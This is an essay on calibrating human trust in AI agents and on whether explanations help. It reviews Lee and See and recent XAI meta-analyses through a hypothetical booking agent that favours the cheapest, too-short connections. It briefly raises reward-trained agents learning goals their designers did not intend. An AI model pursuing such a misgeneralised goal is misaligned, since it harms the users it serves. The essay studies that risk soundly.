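In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving an autopilot switched on. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a system and still work by hand because she has no time to set it up.

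People can rely on a system too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a paper on automated driving, defines calibrated trust as trust that exactly matches the system's capabilities and actual performance. An exact match is hard to check because researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and performance with a success rate.

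Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a system. Performance is what the system has done so far, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. Knowledge of an agent's goals belongs under purpose, but an agent trained by reward may have learned a goal that its designers did not intend, a problem that did not arise for the autopilots of 2004.

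### A booking agent that is right on average

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to book 100 business trips a month, 80 direct and 20 with a connection. The agent books 95% of the direct trips correctly but only 40% of the connecting ones. It has learned to find the lowest fare, and the cheapest connections are often too short to catch. A clerk who books the trips herself gets 80% of each kind right.

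| What the clerk does | Direct trips right (of 80) | Connecting trips right (of 20) | All trips right | Bad bookings accepted | Good bookings redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every booking | 76 | 8 | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| Redoes every booking | 64 | 16 | 80 | 0 | 84 |
| Redoes only connecting trips | 76 | 16 | 92 | 4 | 8 |

*From Text to Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong decisions that people follow. By this measure, a clerk who accepts everything has an over-reliance of 100%, and one who redoes only the connecting trips has 25%. If a redone booking counts as a rejection, a clerk who redoes everything has an under-reliance of 100%, compared with about 10% for one who redoes only the connecting trips.

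*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more strictly, as giving up a correct decision for wrong advice, so people must make their own decision before they see the advice. If that decision already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. A clerk who would have booked the same bad connection without the advice counts as over-reliant under the first definition but not under this one.

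A clerk could also judge the agent's overall success rate correctly and still use the agent badly. If she knows only that it gets 84% of bookings right, she will accept every booking, because 84% is better than her own 80%. She then gets eight fewer good trips a month than in the last row of the table. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because it does not vary with the task or the situation.

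If she knew that the agent had learned to look for the lowest fare, she could suspect that it was booking short connections before anyone missed a flight. But if the company told her only that its designers built the agent to get staff to their meetings, she might trust it more with the trips it handles worst.

### From explanation to better use

The usual case for explaining AI systems to their users has three steps:

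1. An explanation helps the user understand the system.
2. Because she understands it, she trusts it.
3. Because she trusts it, she makes better use of it.

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) propose a model in which explanatory information affects people's understanding, which in turn affects whether they get what they want from a system. Both links depend on the context. One thing people want is appropriately calibrated trust. The paper lists 67 sources that claim a benefit for trust without testing it. Of the 11 sources that did test it, two had positive results, three mixed and six inconclusive.

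Researchers still often assume that explanations help people calibrate their trust. For example, Gyevnár and colleagues gave trust calibration as one reason for developing their explanations of autonomous driving, but they did not measure trust.

In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) criticize the reasoning that explanations lead to trust, which they say is usually implicit. In their reconstruction, a user who can explain a model's prediction uses the explanation to justify a decision to the people it affects, who then trust the model. They object that an explanation is neither sufficient for trust, because the justification may fail to convince anyone, nor necessary, because people may trust a model for its past performance or the reputation of whoever promotes it.

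They also think that current explanation algorithms can only represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people understand. For a spam filter, this might be a rule about the sender's domain. In Lee and See's terms, the rule describes a process, so users would still have to work out an agent's purpose.

The second step has another fault. If the clerk understands the booking agent, she should trust it less with connecting trips, so good understanding does not always produce trust. The argument works better if "trust" is replaced with "calibrated trust". But then an explanation has to help her tell the agent's good decisions from its bad ones, which is much harder than making her feel informed.

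### Can a track record be enough?

The clerk could discover the problem with connections by counting failed trips. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) reviews and disputes several arguments that trust needs only this kind of evidence.

Alex John London compares AI with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabilizer without being sure why it works. Some treatments that made sense in theory turned out to harm patients. London concludes that we should judge algorithms, like treatments, by tested results. Buijsman replies that the doctor, not the drug, makes the decisions, and she can give reasons for prescribing it. He concedes that patients may trust her because of her record rather than her reasons.

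Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma appeal to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. They add that explanation tools lead to a regress, since a person who trusts a model because of a heat map needs a reason to trust the heat map, and then a reason to trust whatever supports that. Buijsman, who does not assess reliabilism itself, doubts that this regress is inevitable, because some tools correctly describe at least part of a model's behaviour. For example, anyone can check a counterfactual explanation by making the suggested change and running the model again.

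In a third argument, Scott Robbins claims that explanations are useful only to people who already know which reasons are acceptable, and that those people could write the reasons into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman points out that we can often judge reasons without being able to write them down as rules, just as most people can recognize good driving but few could program a car to drive well.

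Reliabilism seems right about the direct trips, where a few hundred bookings give the clerk good grounds to accept the next one. As with the drones, though, a good record helps little in a new kind of situation. If the company opens an office on an island, a clerk who knows that the agent looks for the lowest fare can predict that it will choose the cheapest ferry, even if it arrives after the meeting.

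Lee and See, citing research on personal relationships, report that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliability. With a machine, robust trust could also be a disadvantage, because a clerk convinced that the agent shares her goals may dismiss the first few missed connections as bad luck.

### What the experiments found

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call this relationship moderate in the abstract and weak in the main text, and "weak" seems the better description. The correlation is with how much people trusted the systems, whether or not the systems deserved it.

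Many studies measure only what people say about their trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 29 studies that measured trust, defined as perceived confidence in a system's competence, but only two that measured reliance.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) avoids questionnaires for this reason and records whether people follow the AI. It compares counterfactual explanations that give a single value with ones that give an interval. Only the intervals significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and only when participants had full information about the features. This increase is not necessarily an improvement, because more reliance helps only when the AI is right.

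Two recent meta-analyses examined whether explanations help people perform better. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on classification tasks. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 |
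| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

An effect of 0.09 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who got explanations would do better about 52.5% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from the AI's answers and very little from the explanations. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

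*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. It compared people working with an AI to the better of the two working alone. When people got explanations but never learned whether their answers were right, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they got both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, although the margin of error includes zero.

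Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because the clerk could learn from feedback which kinds of explanation tend to accompany bad bookings. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared people with and without it. The studies that gave feedback may differ from the others in other ways, although the result held when the researchers accounted for several of these differences.

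Agents make this kind of learning harder. In a typical experiment, a person could immediately find out whether a label was correct, but the clerk may not hear about a missed connection until weeks after the booking, if at all.

### When explanations increase over-reliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied an assistant that explains an AI's advice in conversation. Explanations increased over-reliance, and the paper attributes this partly to people's better understanding, their higher trust and how useful they found the explanations. People who trusted the AI more were also less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

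This counts against the three-step argument, because the first two steps seem to have succeeded and the third failed. However, the paper deals with perceived understanding, so people may have felt they understood the AI better than they did. The link to over-reliance is also based on correlations.

Explanations can also make no measurable difference. *From Text to Trust* gave people a language model's analyses of each decision, one at a time or all together. Neither format significantly changed their accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

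A general tendency to trust machines doesn't explain over-reliance well either. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, people with this tendency were worse at keeping their correct answers. But Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns advice on single decisions. Winikoff's experiment with a pancake robot and a rescue drone is closer to the use of autonomous agents. In that experiment, explanations did not significantly increase trust, but the participants only read about the machines and never had to rely on them.

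### People like success probabilities

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, tested explanations that give a robot action's probability of success. They recruited 228 people online and analysed the answers of 183, after removing those who had rushed. Each participant saw two actions in each of four scenarios, three with simulated robots and one with a real robot.

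For each action, participants received one of two explanations, chosen at random. A robot on an island might explain a move by its Q-value of −0.411, or by a 65.6% probability of reaching its destination. Participants rated the usefulness of each explanation from 0 to 10.

| Self-rated knowledge of machine learning | People | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–2 out of 10) | 84 | 1.94 | 7.56 |
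| High (8–10 out of 10) | 22 | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The non-experts also preferred explanations that compared two actions. They rated these explanations 7.88 when the explanations used probabilities, against 7.25 for explanations of a single action. The experts slightly preferred explanations of a single action.

The trial shows that developers should not give Q-values to the public. But it is weak evidence that probabilities are the best choice, because almost any ordinary sentence might have done better than a Q-value such as "−0.411". Comparing probabilities with a plain statement of the goal, such as "I moved east because my destination is that way", would have been a stronger test.

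The preference also doesn't show that the probabilities were right. In one scenario, the robot's explanation was either a Q-value of 0.621 or an 89.7% chance of reaching a table. The researchers' conversion formula gives 89.7% for a Q-value of 0.621, but it does not distinguish a distant reward from a risky one. The participants had no way to notice this. They watched the robot and rated its explanations but never had to decide whether to let it continue. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate trust, which they consider the ultimate goal of an explanation.

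### Expecting a mind like one's own

An explanation in terms of goals can be true and still lead people to false conclusions about an agent, a risk that percentages and heat maps mostly avoid. Suppose the booking agent tells the clerk, "I wanted to save the company money." That may be a fair description of its learned goal. But a human assistant who wanted to save money would realize that a missed flight costs more than a better connection, and would cancel the hotel if the meeting was called off. The clerk may expect the same of the agent, which only looks for low fares.

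Lee and See note that people respond to computers socially and that wording affects this response. Software that uses phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tends to appeal to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" appeals to submissive ones, though neither phrase makes the advice better. Lee and See also compare a machine's purpose to benevolence in a person, so users could interpret a stated goal as goodwill. In the Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues, people chose "survive" as the agent's goal too often, perhaps because they would want to survive themselves.

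One could reply that people will imagine a motive whatever the explanation says. In the driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues, many participants mentioned purposes even when they only had to describe what a car did. If users are going to imagine a motive anyway, it is better for the explanation to give them the right one.

This is a good reply if the explanation replaces a worse guess. It does not address the further conclusions the clerk draws, because she can know the right goal without knowing how narrowly the agent pursues it. "It picks the lowest fare and does not check connection times" would give her the goal and its limits, without suggesting that the agent cares about the company's finances.

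An experiment could test whether describing an agent's goal as something it wants leads people to expect sensible human behaviour that the agent does not show. One group would get no explanation, a second would be told what the agent wants, and a third would be told the goal and its limits. All three would then predict what the agent does in situations the explanations did not mention. The concern would be justified if the second group made this mistake more often than the first, and unfounded if it made it less often.

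### When an explanation should lower trust

An explanation should make a user more cautious if it shows that the agent's goal differs from hers, or that the agent relied on something false or unchecked. She should also be more cautious if the explanation conflicts with the agent's behaviour. Lee and See cite research in which a mismatch between the intentions managers conveyed and their actions was particularly damaging to trust.

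More generally, an explanation $e$ should raise trust in a decision only if the agent is more likely to give it when the decision is right than when it is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid e)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{right})}{P(e \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The booking agent gets 40% of connecting trips right. If its explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong bookings, they don't help the clerk tell which are right, and the clerk's confidence in each connecting trip should stay at 40%. This is a realistic danger with a language model.

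Suppose that the agent mentions the connection time in 90% of its good bookings and 10% of its bad ones. If it mentions the connection time, the chance that the booking is good rises to about 86%, so she should accept it. Otherwise the chance falls to about 7%, and she should redo the booking.

How much this helps depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she used to accept every connecting trip, the number she gets right rises from 8 to about 16.5 out of 20. If she already redid all of them, it rises only from 16 to 16.5, though she has fewer to redo. So even an informative explanation may add little for someone who already knows when to check.

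Studies must record reliance separately for good and bad decisions to show whether explanations lower trust when they should. Results from such studies are mixed so far. *From Text to Trust* found no significant change in over-reliance, while *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* found an increase. Berger and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2025 experiment by Tobias Rieger and colleagues, in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's joint performance with it in a dynamic control task.

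Atf and Lewis quote an argument by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues that making a model interpretable can produce distrust as well as trust. Researchers who judge explanations by how much they raise trust would therefore count an explanation as a failure if it led the clerk to check every connection.
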